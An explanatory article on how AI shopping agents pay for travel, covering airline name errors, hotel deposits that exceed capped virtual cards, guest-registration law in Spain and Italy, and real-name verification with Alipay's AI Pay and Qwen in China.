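Suppose she doesn't need a bag, but the agent types "Katie Jones" in both name fields. The price is under the cap, so the issuer approves the payment and the airline issues a ticket, and nobody notices the wrong name until Catherine shows her passport.

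If the airline corrects the name for free, she loses some time. Otherwise she may need a new ticket. *Does the TSA Secure Flight program mean more money for the airlines?*, an older consumer column, reports that airlines would add a note to the booking about a small error but often said that only a new ticket was certain to work. If the new ticket costs 640 dollars and the airline won't refund the first, she will have paid 1,220 dollars, more than twice the cap. She would pay for the second ticket herself, so the cap on the agent's card wouldn't apply to it.

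### Waiting for approval or risking a mistake

If the agent has to ask Catherine first, she can catch the wrong name, but the fare may rise before she answers. If there is a 10% chance that it rises by 60 dollars while the agent waits, waiting costs 6 dollars on average. With the error rates assumed earlier for purchases through Link, a review saves an average of 1% of the price, or 5.80 dollars here, which is about the same as the cost of waiting.

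These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change which choice is better. If the last cheap seats are selling quickly and the fare could rise by 200 dollars, the same 10% chance gives waiting an expected cost of 20 dollars. If a wrong date would also waste a non-refundable hotel booking, the review is worth more. When Catherine loses a fare, she still has her money and can choose another flight or stay at home, but after a non-refundable mistake she may have to buy a second ticket to make the trip she planned.

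For many flights, US rules remove the need to choose. If a booking is made at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. With a hold, the agent can reserve the seat and wait for Catherine's approval. With free cancellation, the agent can buy immediately and she can check the name, dates and airports that evening.

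The agent has to know which arrangement applies. The 24-hour rule covers bookings made directly with an airline, so a traveller who uses an agency to avoid a card check may give up this protection. Wu also warns that an AI may mention the rule when the flight leaves in less than a week and the rule doesn't apply. If the agent paid with a one-time card, Catherine should check before cancelling that a refund to the closed number will reach her.

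Mario Gavira, a travel marketing executive writing for PhocusWire, imagines an agent that books a trip with a virtual card while its owner sleeps. That seems reasonable if the owner can cancel the fare the next morning. If the ticket is non-refundable and the flight leaves in three days, the agent should wait until the owner wakes up, even if the price might rise overnight.

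## Paying for a hotel and checking in

Unlike an airline, which usually charges the whole fare before the trip, a hotel may charge nothing until the guest arrives and then ask for a deposit on top of the room price. The card an agent used for the booking may therefore have to work again weeks later, when a one-time card has probably stopped working and a tight cap may leave too little for the deposit. Countries such as Spain and Italy also require hotels to register their guests, and an agent can do only part of the registration.

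### Three ways to pay for a room

Some guests pay for the room in full when they book. A one-time card suits this well because the hotel or booking site charges it once, straight away.

Many hotels instead keep a card number as a guarantee and charge it only if the guest cancels late or never arrives. Hilton charges for the first night, plus tax, if a guest cancels less than 48 hours before check-in, according to Lupo, who writes about credit cards for the comparison site WalletHub. Marriott's *Credit Card Revenue Protection Update* (2018) describes a test, run at booking, of whether a card is valid. Marriott introduced it at hotels in the United States and Canada because of losses from no-shows and late cancellations. A one-time card might pass this test in May and still fail in July, when the hotel tries to charge for a missed night.

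Other guests pay at the desk. Marriott's *Mobile Check-In Credit Card Best Practices* (2017) told hotels to get the issuer's approval for the room, tax and extras when the guest arrived, before handing over the keys. If the issuer declined, staff were to swipe a different card. This applied even to guests who had already checked in on their phones.

| Arrangement | One-time card | Prepaid card |
| --- | --- | --- |
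| Guest pays at booking | Pays for the room, but usually can't cover a later deposit | Pays for the room if the balance is large enough |
| Hotel keeps a card as a guarantee | May secure the booking, but a later charge will probably fail | Works if the hotel accepts it and the money is still there |
| Guest pays at the desk | Usually fails, because the number has stopped working or the hotel wants to see a card | Works at some hotels if the balance covers the room, taxes, fees and deposit |

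Companies that issue single-use cards advise against using them for hotels. Spendesk's *Payments FAQ* recommends a card that allows several payments, because Spendesk's single-use cards expire at the end of the following month. A single-use card created when an agent books in May for a July stay would expire on 30 June. Spendesk also suggests choosing "pay now" over "pay at hotel" where the website offers both.

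Revolut, a financial technology company, is stricter. Its *Limits for single-use virtual cards* rules out deposits, as well as subscriptions and other recurring payments. Revolut also replaces the card's details after each use, so a hotel that saved the number at booking can't use it again at check-in.

### A 420-dollar stay on a 450-dollar card

Hotels ask for a deposit because guests can run up charges after they arrive. Arlo Hotels' *The Layperson’s Version* says the group holds between $100 and $500 at check-in, depending on the hotel and sometimes the length of the stay. The hold covers room service, restaurant meals, the minibar, late check-out and any damage. If a guest's charges exceed it, Arlo places a second hold. Other hotels combine the deposit with the room charge. Arizona Grand Resort & Spa's *Payment Policy Information* describes a single hold that covers the room, tax, resort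 fee and $100 a day for extras.

The hotel may never collect this money, but the issuer counts it against the cap as long as the hold lasts.

Suppose an agent books a room for three nights for 420 dollars and gives the hotel a reusable card with a total cap of 450. The hotel also holds 50 dollars a night for extras, or 150 dollars. The room and the hold together come to 570 dollars, which is 120 more than the cap, although the owner probably thought of the 30 dollars above the room price as a safety margin.

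| How the hotel charges | What happens on the 450-dollar card |
| --- | --- |
| 420 dollars at booking, then a 150-dollar hold on arrival | The room is paid for, but the issuer declines the deposit because only 30 dollars remain |
| One hold of 570 dollars on arrival | The issuer declines the whole amount |
| A 150-dollar hold on arrival, then 420 dollars at check-out | The deposit goes through, but the room charge fails if the hold is still in place, because only 300 dollars remain |

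If the guest buys nothing extra, the final bill will be 420 dollars. That is less than the cap, but the cap can still block the stay. In the first case, the guest has paid for a room and may still not get the key.

If the hotel charges in a foreign currency, the margin is even smaller. Spendesk advises adding 6% for currency fees. On 420 dollars, that is about 25 dollars, which leaves less than 5 dollars of the original 30.

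The hold can also outlast the stay. Arizona Grand warns that a guest's bank may take up to ten days to release it. Suppose the agent's card has a monthly cap of 1,000 dollars. If the first stay cost 420 dollars but 570 still count against the cap, the agent can't pay 450 dollars for the next hotel. WalletHub points out that on a debit card, a hold freezes money in the guest's checking account.

### A higher cap, a reusable card or a second card

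The owner could raise the cap to 570 dollars, or a little more to allow for currency fees, but it's better to wait until the agent has booked. If the agent starts with 600 dollars, it might choose a room for 590, and the deposit would fail again. Keeping the cap at 450 dollars during the search and raising it on the day of arrival limits the price of the room and leaves enough for the deposit. This takes a minute, but the owner has to remember to do it, and the hotel can then bill actual expenses against the extra 150 dollars.

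Someone other than the owner might incur those expenses. Marriott's *Digital entry terms of use* let anyone staying in the room charge purchases to it unless the guest tells the front desk otherwise. The terms also allow a cleaning fee if there is evidence of smoking. As with company cards, a hotel can sometimes capture more than the issuer authorised, so the final charge can exceed even the higher cap.

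A reusable card still works when the guest arrives, but one with 30 dollars left can't cover a 150-dollar deposit. The owner also needs a higher cap, and gives up a one-time number's protection against later theft. Locking the card to one merchant would reduce this risk. But if the agent books through a travel website that charges the card first, the card could lock to the website and then be declined at the hotel.

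The guest can also hand over a second card. According to Citi's guide, *Book a hotel room for someone else*, the guest may need their own card at check-in for the minibar or room service, even when the buyer has paid for the whole room in advance. In the example, the agent pays 420 dollars with its capped card and the guest puts the 150-dollar deposit on an ordinary credit card. The hotel then has the guest's real card number, and the agent's cap doesn't limit dinner or other charges to that card.

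For most leisure trips, this is the best of the three options. The guest has to be at the hotel anyway, and the cap was meant to control the agent's spending, not the guest's charges during the stay. It works less well for an employee whose company paid for the room, because the hold ties up the employee's own credit, or their own money if they have only a debit card.

### When the hotel wants to see the card

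Hotels can refuse a card that the issuer would approve. Lupo says Hilton guests must show a photo ID and the card used for the reservation, and that the names on both should match. Arizona Grand swipes a card at check-in and uses the guest's ID to verify the name on the reservation and who owns the card. If the agent booked with a virtual card, the guest can't swipe it. Spendesk tells customers to open the card in its app if a hotel asks to see it, but warns that the travel and hotel industry often requires physical cards.

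One Mile at a Time's *Family Denied Marriott Room Due To Check-In Quirk* describes a family who completed mobile check-in for a Marriott property in Las Vegas and arrived without a physical credit card. The hotel refused a mobile payment and an authorisation form, and the family slept in their car. Marriott's head office later acknowledged an "inconsistency" between what it advertised and what the hotel did. One blog's account of one hotel is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that mobile check-in doesn't guarantee a key.

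Marriott's 2017 guidance let hotels swipe the cards of loyalty members who had just joined or hadn't stayed in the past year. If an agent opened a loyalty account to get its owner a cheaper rate, the owner would be a new member covered by this guidance.

Rules on prepaid cards vary between hotels. WalletHub advises guests to call ahead and ask which payment methods the hotel accepts at check-in and how large the deposit is. An agent could email these questions to the hotel before it books.

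If the cardholder isn't the guest, many hotels use a third-party authorisation form. A mother who buys her daughter a room could fill one in, and so could a company paying for an employee. The forms ask for more than the card number:

- Sandman Hotel Group's *Credit Card Authorization Form* requires clear photos of the front and back of the card and a copy of a government ID. Customers have to follow its instructions for the hotel to process the request 72 hours before check-in.
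- DoubleTree by Hilton Virginia Beach's *Credit Card Authorization Form* lets the cardholder approve the room and tax separately from extras, and asks for a signature and a copy of the cardholder's driving licence.
- Marriott's *Credit card authorization form*, from a Courtyard hotel, lists types of expense such as parking, restaurant meals and laundry. The cardholder can also enter an amount that the charges must not exceed.

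The last of these resembles a spending cap with merchant categories. It is more precise in one way, because the front desk can tell whether a charge is for the room or a bottle of wine, and the card issuer usually can't. But the limit works only if hotel staff read the form.

An agent could fill in most of the fields on a card authorization form. It couldn't photograph the back of a virtual card, and if it signed for the cardholder, the form would no longer prove that the cardholder had agreed. Some hotels don't accept these forms. According to Rutgers' *Third party credit card payments*, the university's inn has stopped taking them and instead lets clients who can't present the card at check-in prepay in full. An agent could use a one-time card for that payment, though the guest might need another card for extras.

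### How travel agencies pay hotels with virtual cards

Online travel agencies have long used virtual cards to pay hotels, so the technology alone doesn't explain hotels' difficulties with an AI agent's card. Expedia offers hotels two payment arrangements, according to Sirvoy, a provider of hotel booking software. Under Hotel Collect, the guest pays the hotel, while under Expedia Collect, the guest pays Expedia, which sends the hotel a virtual card to charge.

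Booking.com works in a similar way for rooms that guests pay for on its website. It includes a digital Mastercard with each of these reservations, according to Cloudbeds' guide for hotels, *Booking.com Virtual Credit Card (VCC)*. Each card has its own number, balance and activation date, and Booking.com never reuses the details. The hotel types the number into its card terminal and doesn't need to validate the card beforehand.

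This card has a spending cap and a single purpose, much like one an AI agent might use. It works better because the hotel and the travel agency have already agreed on several things that entering a card number in a booking form does not settle.

Cloudbeds' *Booking.com VCC FAQ* says a hotel can charge a Booking.com virtual card from the day of arrival until 365 days after check-out. By comparison, the one-time card in Stripe's guide for Link expires 12 hours after the agent requests it.

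HRS, which arranges hotel stays for companies, attaches payment instructions to its booking confirmations. The instructions list the services the hotel may charge to the virtual card, according to HRS's *Virtual Credit Card (VCC)*. If the list includes breakfast but not the minibar, reception knows to ask for another card before the guest uses the minibar.

An example in Booking.com's developer guide, *Managing payment and payout details*, gives "Booking.com" as the name on the card, so the hotel has no reason to expect that name to match the guest's passport.

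**What hotels pay to accept virtual cards.** Mastercard says its virtual card programme for travel companies has several tiers and rates so that buyers and hotels can negotiate terms. When an AI agent pays with one of Link's cards, the merchant may find out only afterwards that it has paid a commercial fee.

**Which booking the money belongs to.** HBX Group, which owns the hotel wholesaler Hotelbeds, issues one card per booking. The hotel looks the card up under the booking reference, charges it and sends an invoice. Visa lets travel agencies attach the booking reference, travel dates or destination to a card. (Visa calls these "agent cards", but the agent is a travel agency.)

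These cards still fail sometimes. RoomRaccoon's *Why Some Booking.com Virtual Credit Cards (VCCs) Are Not Autocharged*, a help page for hotels updated in October 2025, says the money can arrive up to five days after the activation date. If a hotel's software charges the card on the first day, it will be declined. Sirvoy warns that a Booking.com card can also show a zero balance but still work. In both cases the hotel knows which company owes it money, so it has less reason to demand payment from the guest.

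An owner can benefit from these agreements without having one of their own. For example, the agent can book a prepaid room through Expedia with a one-time card capped at 450 dollars. Expedia charges the card once, for 420 dollars, and pays the hotel with its own virtual card. The hotel never receives the agent's card number, so it doesn't matter that the number stops working after that charge. The guest brings an ordinary card for the deposit.

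The agent has to avoid Hotel Collect bookings, because the hotel charges the agent's card for these and all the earlier problems apply again. As with a flight, the agent should also check that a refund to a closed one-time card would reach the owner.

### Registering guests in Spain

A hotel may have to report who is staying in a room as well as take payment for it. Ministerio del Interior's *Real Decreto 933/2021* (2021) requires hotels, holiday flats and booking platforms in Spain to collect guests' details and send them to the government. A host must send the details within 24 hours of the booking and again within 24 hours of the start of the stay.

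An agent can type all the details the decree lists. They include each guest's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and ID number, as well as payment information, including the card's number, expiry date and holder.

Every guest over 14 has to sign the registration form, and the host is responsible for making sure the details match the guest's ID. If an agent books a room for "Katie" and her passport says Catherine, the hotel may have sent the wrong name to the government before she arrives, and the host should then correct it. The decree requires guests' documents to be "exhibidos o facilitados" (shown or supplied), but doesn't explicitly require guests to do this in person. That seems to allow remote check-in, but the guest still has to sign, and an agent signing for them would defeat the purpose of the signature.

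Hotels say the decree requires up to 42 items, while the ministry says only 13 are compulsory, according to El País' *Interior negocia con hoteles y agencias de viajes* (2026). Xataka's *España incumple las normas con el registro de viajeros* reports that means of payment is one of the 13. Hosts who don't comply face fines of 100 to 30,000 euros, according to El Español's *Del BOE a la mesa de negociación* (2026), so reception staff have good reason to ask for details that an agent left out.

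El País reports that the ministry defends the register as a tool against terrorism and organised crime, and credits its online platform with 18,000 search and arrest orders in 2023 and 2024. That total doesn't show how many of those cases needed a card number as well as a name.

On 4 June 2026 the European Commission opened an infringement case against Spain (European Commission, *June infringements package*, 2026). It considers the range of data excessive, partly because it includes payment data. It also considers the three-year storage period disproportionate and objects that police access isn't limited to specific purposes. CEHAT (2026), the Spanish hotel confederation, called for the decree's immediate repeal and warned that storing card data makes hotels a target for hackers. A one-time card reduces the risk from stolen card data, but it doesn't protect the passport number and home address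 stored with it.

By 29 June the ministry had halted work on the order meant to set out the details, according to Nexotur's *Interior paraliza la Orden Ministerial del registro de viajeros* (2026). Halting this work didn't repeal the decree, so guests should still expect to provide an ID and sign.

### Italy's ruling on remote check-in

Since 1931, Italian law has barred hosts from accepting guests without valid ID. Hosts must also report guests' details to the police within 24 hours of arrival, or within six hours for stays of a day or less.

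Many owners of short-term rentals had stopped meeting their guests. They collected a photo of the ID online and sent a code for the door or a key box. In November 2024 the head of the Italian police said in an instruction that this didn't satisfy the law. An association of non-hotel hosts challenged the instruction, and a court in Rome annulled it in 2025.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2025), reversed that decision on 21 November. It held that a host must check by sight that the person who arrives is the person on the document. Receiving a copy of the document and sending a code isn't enough, because the host has no evidence of who turned up, or when.

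The lower court had found the requirement disproportionate, partly because a guest who passes the check can still let strangers into the flat afterwards. The Consiglio di Stato replied that the check deters people and gives the police someone to trace if a guest lets someone else use their name. That's a fair answer, although the police instruction included no data on how often people had abused key boxes. The Consiglio di Stato considered such data unnecessary because the security risks were so well known.

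Under the ruling, a host can use a video link at the entrance instead of meeting guests in person, if it shows, at that moment, that the guest matches the ID. The court's examples are a digital peephole and a QR code that captures a still image. The court didn't decide whether software, rather than a person, could compare the face with the photo. Tuscany's administrative court has since taken the same view in a case from Florence, accepting live remote checks and rejecting key boxes without them, according to QuiFinanza's *Affitti brevi, il check-in da remoto è valido ma con controllo visivo*.

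An agent can send the guest's details ahead, but it should be careful how it sends the ID. On 29 April 2026, Italy's data protection authority told hotels not to let staff photograph or share guests' documents through phones or messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Once hotels have reported a guest to the police, they must also delete any copies and keep only the receipt for that report, for five years, according to Italia Tavola's *Un hotel può conservare la foto della carta d'identità*. An OpenClaw agent that takes instructions over WhatsApp might well try to send a passport photo the same way, but the hotel's check-in page would be a better choice, if it has one.

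Before paying for a non-refundable flat in Italy, the agent should also ask how the host will identify the guests. If the host needs to meet them at the door, guests who land at midnight could be unable to get into a flat they have already paid for.

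## Real-name checks on travel and payment in China

In China, people must pass real-name verification to open a payment account, board a train or plane, or stay at a hotel. The company ties the account, ticket or stay to an official identity document and must refuse anyone it can't identify. The Counter-Terrorism Law requires these checks from businesses in finance, accommodation and long-distance passenger transport, among others.

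An agent can't pass these checks for its owner, but it can use an account whose owner has already passed one. For example, Qwen, the AI app of the e-commerce company Alibaba, pays for purchases through Alipay, the payment service of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Alipay has already verified the customer's identity.

| Where | When the check happens | What it needs | What an agent can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
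| Payment account | When the owner opens the account, and sometimes again later | ID details that match outside records, often with a face scan | Use the account afterwards, with the owner's permission |
| Train | At purchase and again before boarding | ID details to buy, then the passenger and the same document | Enter the details |
| Flight | At purchase and again at the airport | ID details to buy, then the passenger and the document | Enter the details |
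| Hotel | At every check-in | The guest and their document | Book the room |

### Verifying the payment account

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued rules in 2015 that let customers spend more of the money held in a payment account if they pass more identity checks. If the payment company has confirmed the customer's identity with only one outside source, such as a bank, the account can pay out a total of 1,000 yuan (about 140 dollars) over its lifetime. Three sources raise the limit to 100,000 yuan a year, and five raise it to 200,000. Payments from a linked bank card don't count towards these limits.

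Under the same rules, if the company asks for fewer than two types of proof, the customer can spend at most 1,000 yuan a day from the balance, and the company has to cover losses. The limit is in effect a legal spending cap on unattended payments. The duty to cover losses would protect the customer against theft, but it's less clear that a wrong order by the customer's own agent would count as a loss.

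The owner normally still confirms each payment, with a password, fingerprint or face scan.

### Train tickets and the document behind them

China's railways carried more than 4.6 billion passenger trips in 2025. The state railway's 12306 website and app are the only official place to buy tickets online. The Ministry of Transport (交通运输部) set the identity rules in *铁路旅客车票实名制管理办法* (2022), in force since January 2023.

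A buyer must supply the passenger's ID, or the details from it, to buy, change or refund a ticket. Online, the details are enough, so an agent can type them. The buyer doesn't have to be the passenger, so a father can let his agent buy his daughter's ticket with his payment account, as long as the agent enters her ID number.

The railway checks that the ticket, the passenger and the document used for the purchase match before boarding, and must turn the passenger away if they don't. A passenger from Hong Kong might have both a mainland travel permit and a residence permit, and 12306 accepts either. If the agent buys the ticket with her travel permit number and she brings only the residence permit, staff must refuse her, even though both documents are genuine and hers. An agent should therefore tell the passenger which document to bring, as well as the time of the train.

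A foreigner who has lost a passport can use a police report of the loss to buy a train ticket at a staffed window, but the regulation doesn't allow that report for online purchases. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Railway* (2026) still listed the report in June as a way for foreigners to get a ticket. An agent could find the nearest station, but the traveller would have to buy the ticket there in person.

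A 12306 account also has its own security checks, which can include a code sent to the account holder's phone. An account can store up to 30 passengers, and one order can include 19 tickets, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *New Changes to Ticket Purchase on 12306 from Oct 25*. This makes family trips easier for an agent to book, but a wrong order could cost far more than a single fare. Each passenger still needs their own document at the station.

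### Flights, hotels and face scans

Air travel works similarly. The agent enters the passenger's name and ID number when it books, and airport security later compares the ID document with the person. Many airports use face scans for this, but the passenger must be there either way.

A hotel must check each guest's identity document and register the guest on arrival, even if the guest has a verified payment account or has stayed there before.

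Chinese hotels have often scanned guests' faces to compare them with the photo on their ID. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security have limited this since June 2025. A business can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method achieves the same purpose, and it has to offer a reasonable alternative to people who refuse. A guest can ask the receptionist to check the ID by eye instead, but still has to be at the desk, so the rules don't make check-in easier for an AI agent.

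### Ordering bubble tea through Qwen

Alipay introduced AI Pay, its payment service for agents, in 2025. In January 2026, it published a set of technical rules for such purchases, the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, and Qwen was the first app to adopt it. Sing Tao Headline's *支付宝推中国首个AI Agent商业协定 可用对话购物 「付费仍由用户主导」* (2026) follows an order for bubble tea:

1. The user tells Qwen to order a bubble tea.
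2. Qwen uses the user's location to suggest drinks nearby, compares prices and applies any coupons.
3. The user taps "choose it" next to a drink.
4. The user confirms the payment in Alipay, and Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's delivery service, handles the order.

All of this takes place inside Qwen, so the agent never fills in a card form and no shop has to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar program. The user approves each purchase, much as with Stripe's Link, but picks from a list of actual products instead of reading the agent's description of one, which makes a wrong drink fairly easy to spot.

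Qwen can also book travel through Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Adds Agentic and Payments Capabilities to Consumer AI App*. In May, Alibaba fully connected Qwen to Taobao, its main shopping site, and the connection includes after-sales service.

### Letting the agent buy while the user is away

The protocol also has a delegated mode, which Alipay recommends for flights and hotels. The user sets a time window, a maximum amount and a range of merchants, and the agent can then buy while the user is offline. This is more flexible than reserving money in India because it can cover more than one seller.

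Alipay has moved more slowly in practice. Caixin Global's *AI Agents Ignite Global Battle for the Future of Payments* (2026) reported in March that AI Pay required the user's confirmation and that Qwen mostly added a conversational interface to existing systems. Abao, an assistant that Alipay added to its app in June, needs the account holder to confirm every payment and can't transfer money or invest. 聯合新聞網's *AI成交易主體腳步近了 陸「AI版支付寶」正式發布* reports that when a tester asked it to invest 500 yuan a month, it only opened the page for setting this up.

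By September, Alipay had announced features that give agents more independence. An agent can reorder goods at fixed intervals, buy when a price falls below the user's target, or order as soon as a product is back in stock, according to 李 (2026), in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*. Alipay also said it would launch a wallet agent to check the shopping agent. If someone asks Qwen for a coffee, Qwen chooses it, and the wallet agent checks the order against the user's request and budget. The wallet agent pays only once the order is complete. A related system from Ant allows payments that are within the user's permission, asks the user about doubtful ones, and refuses those that clearly exceed the permission.

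The wallet agent's check could catch mistakes that a spending cap can't. Suppose a user in Shanghai allows up to 1,500 yuan for a flight to Chengdu on Friday, and the booking agent finds one on Saturday for 1,480. The wallet agent has the original request, so it might detect the wrong date. It would probably not detect that the booking agent had entered the user's old passport number, and the user would find out at the airport. The wallet agent might also misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way as the booking agent. Alipay hasn't published error rates.

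### The volumes that Alipay claims

Alipay (2026) announced that AI Pay had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week of February and had passed 100 million users that month. Both figures are much larger than any that Visa, Mastercard or Stripe has published about agents, but they come from a press release and don't separate small purchases, such as bubble tea, from travel bookings, such as flights.

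The February week seems exceptional compared with later activity. By 26 May, Alipay had counted 300 million agent payments in total, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI支付突破3億筆 支付寶發布全球首個AI錢包、Token Pay*. If both figures measure the same thing, that week accounted for 40% of the total. Even if the other 180 million payments all came in the 15 weeks after it, they averaged only 12 million a week, a tenth of the February figure.

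李 reports that, according to Alipay in September, the number of purchases people delegated to agents had risen sevenfold in five months. After such a quiet spring, that growth might only bring the weekly total back to near February's. The figures show that many people use the service, but they are much weaker evidence that people use it regularly, and they don't measure how often an agent bought the wrong thing.

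### Why a verified account meets fewer stops

An agent paying with a virtual card is unknown to each shop it buys from. When Qwen orders from Taobao, the shop, the payment service and the agent all belong to Alibaba or its affiliate, which verified the customer long ago and can recognise its own software. Caixin Global's *When AI Spends, Card Networks Scramble to Keep Payments Safe* (2026) draws this contrast, noting that Alibaba has both a language model and a payment licence, while card networks depend on outside AI developers, which complicates liability.

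The verified account matters more than who made the agent. Fintech News Hong Kong reports that Alipay also accepts OpenClaw-type agents and Anthropic's Claude Code. The owner has to switch the service on, verify their identity and authorise each payment. After that, an OpenClaw agent should face about as few interruptions at payment as Qwen does, at least with merchants set up for AI Pay.

A train ticket is a harder test because 12306 belongs to the state railway, not Alibaba. In 每日经济新闻's *AI版支付宝来了，巨头们为何争相抢占超级入口* (2026), a reporter asked Abao about high-speed trains to Nanjing. Abao listed them and displayed 12306's mini-program, a small app that runs inside Alipay. Tapping a train opened the mini-program, where the reporter could buy a ticket after giving authorisation. For a McDonald's chicken burger, by contrast, Abao found a nearby restaurant, put the burger in the basket and opened the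 payment page by itself, so the reporter only had to confirm.

The account still helped with the train, because the reporter didn't have to find the website or give the agent a card number. But the reporter had to take over sooner than for the burger, and would have to show the right document at the station however they bought the ticket.

A hotel booking should similarly be split between the agent and the guest. bne IntelliNews' *China's Alipay launches AI Pay for autonomous agents* suggests that an agent could search for a room, choose one, book it and pay without the user opening another app. That would remove most of the work before the trip, but the guest would still have to go through the identity check at the desk. Some hotels also waive the deposit for guests with a good score from Zhima Credit, Ant's credit-scoring service, and a virtual card can't offer that benefit.

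### What regulators say about automated ticket buying

Chinese authorities have twice this year summoned the same seven companies that sell train tickets, including Fliggy, which Qwen uses for travel.

On 10 April, the Cyberspace Administration told online travel platforms not to use automated programs for "large-scale, high-frequency ticket-snatching operations" that interfere with 12306's security checks or normal running, according to AsiaOne's *China warns online travel platforms against automated train ticket programmes*. It based the warning on China's rules for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *China summons online-travel platforms, warns against ticket-grabbing bots* (2026).

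The second summons, on 11 June, was mainly about how the companies treat customers. According to 新华网's *7家涉火车票销售第三方平台被约谈* (2026), the market regulator objected that they advertised paid help with waiting lists and seat selection, and that they improperly collected and used personal data. These services have no tickets of their own. 聯合新聞網's *誆稱「候補幫搶」 中國大陸火車票銷售第三方平台被約談* explains that their programs repeatedly refresh 12306, cancel orders, and hold and release seats, while customers pay for a place on a waiting list that 12306 offers free.

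Both statements are aimed at travel companies, not people's own agents. An agent that buys one ticket for its owner is hardly a large-scale operation. But an agent that checks for a cancelled seat every two seconds before the Lunar New Year puts the same load on 12306 as a ticket-grabbing program, and a million users might give their agents the same instruction. The company running those agents would struggle to argue that each was acting alone. This may be one reason Abao hands the user over to 12306 instead of buying the ticket itself, though Alipay hasn't said so.

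Alipay's September feature for buying below a target price is called "AI帮你抢", roughly "AI grabs it for you". The name uses the same verb as the train-booking services that regulators had criticised three months earlier. Alipay presented the feature as a tool for online shopping, where an unattended purchase does not interfere with a public booking system.

People who want to book train tickets automatically may not need an agent. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *12306 China Railway Unveils New Features* (2024), 12306 began testing a service in December 2024 that submits orders for passengers who have filled in the details and paid in advance. An agent could still help its owner compare trains and prepare the form.

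The most detailed proposals on payments come from companies. UnionPay, China's main card network, tested its own protocol for agents in April, including a flight booking on the travel app Umetrip. It wants a register of approved agents, similar to the certification of cash machines, and real-name verification of the agents' users. An investigator could then trace a bad purchase to a particular agent and person. UnionPay regards today's agents as assistants and expects them to gain limited independence first in simple payments such as phone top-ups.

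### Depending on one platform

Someone who orders lunch through Qwen every working day avoids a login, a card form and often a delivery form each time, and still sees the order before paying. Alipay has also extended its compensation scheme for account losses to AI Pay.

A single group of companies can choose the product, sell it, take the payment and decide whether the agent acted within its permission. When Qwen compares prices, Alibaba gains if the cheapest offer shown is on Taobao. If the customer disputes an order, most of the evidence is in Alibaba's and Ant's records. If Alipay suspends the account by mistake, the customer may lose the agent, the means of payment and access to a 12306 ticket order all at once. By contrast, a person whose capped card stops working can give the agent another one.

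In September, Ant combined Alipay, its digital payments business and Zhima Credit into one division, according to ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026). Ant hasn't said that an agent's purchases will affect anyone's credit score, but customers would have good reason to ask whether they will.

Competition limits this dependence somewhat. WeChat Pay, Alipay's main rival, introduced an "AI card" for an agent called WorkBuddy in June, according to Cheng in *Alipay wants more than a supporting role in the AI era*. Many people in China have both payment apps, so they could move an agent's work from one to the other, though they would have to verify their identity with both.

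Real-name accounts also make it harder to keep an agent's budget separate. An agent on Alipay uses the same account that shows the owner's bank cards, investments and credit. The owner can set a maximum for delegated purchases and review them in Alipay's AI Wallet, but that limit depends on Alipay's software, whereas a prepaid card limits spending to its balance.

Anonymous budgets are practically impossible, because even the 1,000-yuan account requires one identity check. Privacy and Link also verify their virtual card customers, but an owner can use a different card number at each shop, which makes it harder for the shops to combine their records. Alipay keeps the bubble tea, the train to Nanjing and the hotel there in one history under one verified name.

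Visitors from abroad may be able to combine a verified account with a spending cap. Alipay lets them link foreign debit and credit cards. If it accepts a virtual card capped at 100 dollars, a visitor's agent could use the verified account but spend no more than 100 dollars. The visitor would still need a passport to board a train and check in at a hotel.
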